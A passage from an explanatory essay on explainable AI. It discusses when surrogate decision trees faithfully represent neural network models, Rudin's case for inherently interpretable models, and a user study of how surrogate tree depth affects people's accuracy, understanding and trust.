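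The lung study used highlighted images, so it provides little evidence about trees. And a surrogate that relies on a correlated feature fails to provide what Hatherley and colleagues value, because its reader will expect the network to respond to changes in debt when the network responds only to repayments. Their defence works for surrogates that pass a test on altered inputs, but a high agreement rate on ordinary inputs isn't enough.

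Rudin's main recommendation is to use a readable model from the start, and none of these replies addresses it. Rudin reports that on data with meaningful features, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones, and that three short rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. Before building a surrogate, the lender should check whether a small tree trained on the true labels predicts defaults as well as its network. If it does, the lender can use that tree for its decisions and has no need to build a surrogate or measure its fidelity.

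### How people respond to deeper trees

A deeper surrogate usually has a higher agreement rate, but it doesn't necessarily help people understand the network better. Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI* with 57 psychology students at Cardiff University. The students learned to tell which of two regions a wine came from, using seven measurements such as alcohol content and colour intensity. They were told that an AI could do this almost perfectly and that they should try to match its performance.

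Three groups had an on-screen decision tree that approximated the AI, with a depth of one, two or three tests. A control group had no tree. Everyone classified 60 wines with feedback on each answer, then 60 without. The groups with trees then did another round without the tree or feedback.

The three groups with trees were about equally accurate and much more accurate than the control group. Students with the deepest tree took roughly three times as long per decision as those with the shallowest, yet they rated their understanding of the AI and their trust in it higher. Students generally trusted the AI less with the two shallower trees than with no tree. Accuracy fell significantly once the tree was gone, which suggests that the students had partly been following the tree instead of learning the pattern.

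Zhang and colleagues use depth as a stand-in for fidelity and don't report each tree's agreement rate, so the experiment can't show how much a given rise in agreement helps. The task was also easy with any of the trees, so a deeper one had little room to raise accuracy. The ratings still rose, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because students who had put more effort into following a deep tree were reluctant to call the system untrustworthy. If the bank's investigators say a larger tree helped them understand the fraud network, the bank should test this by asking them to predict the network's labels for new transactions, including some with a single feature changed.
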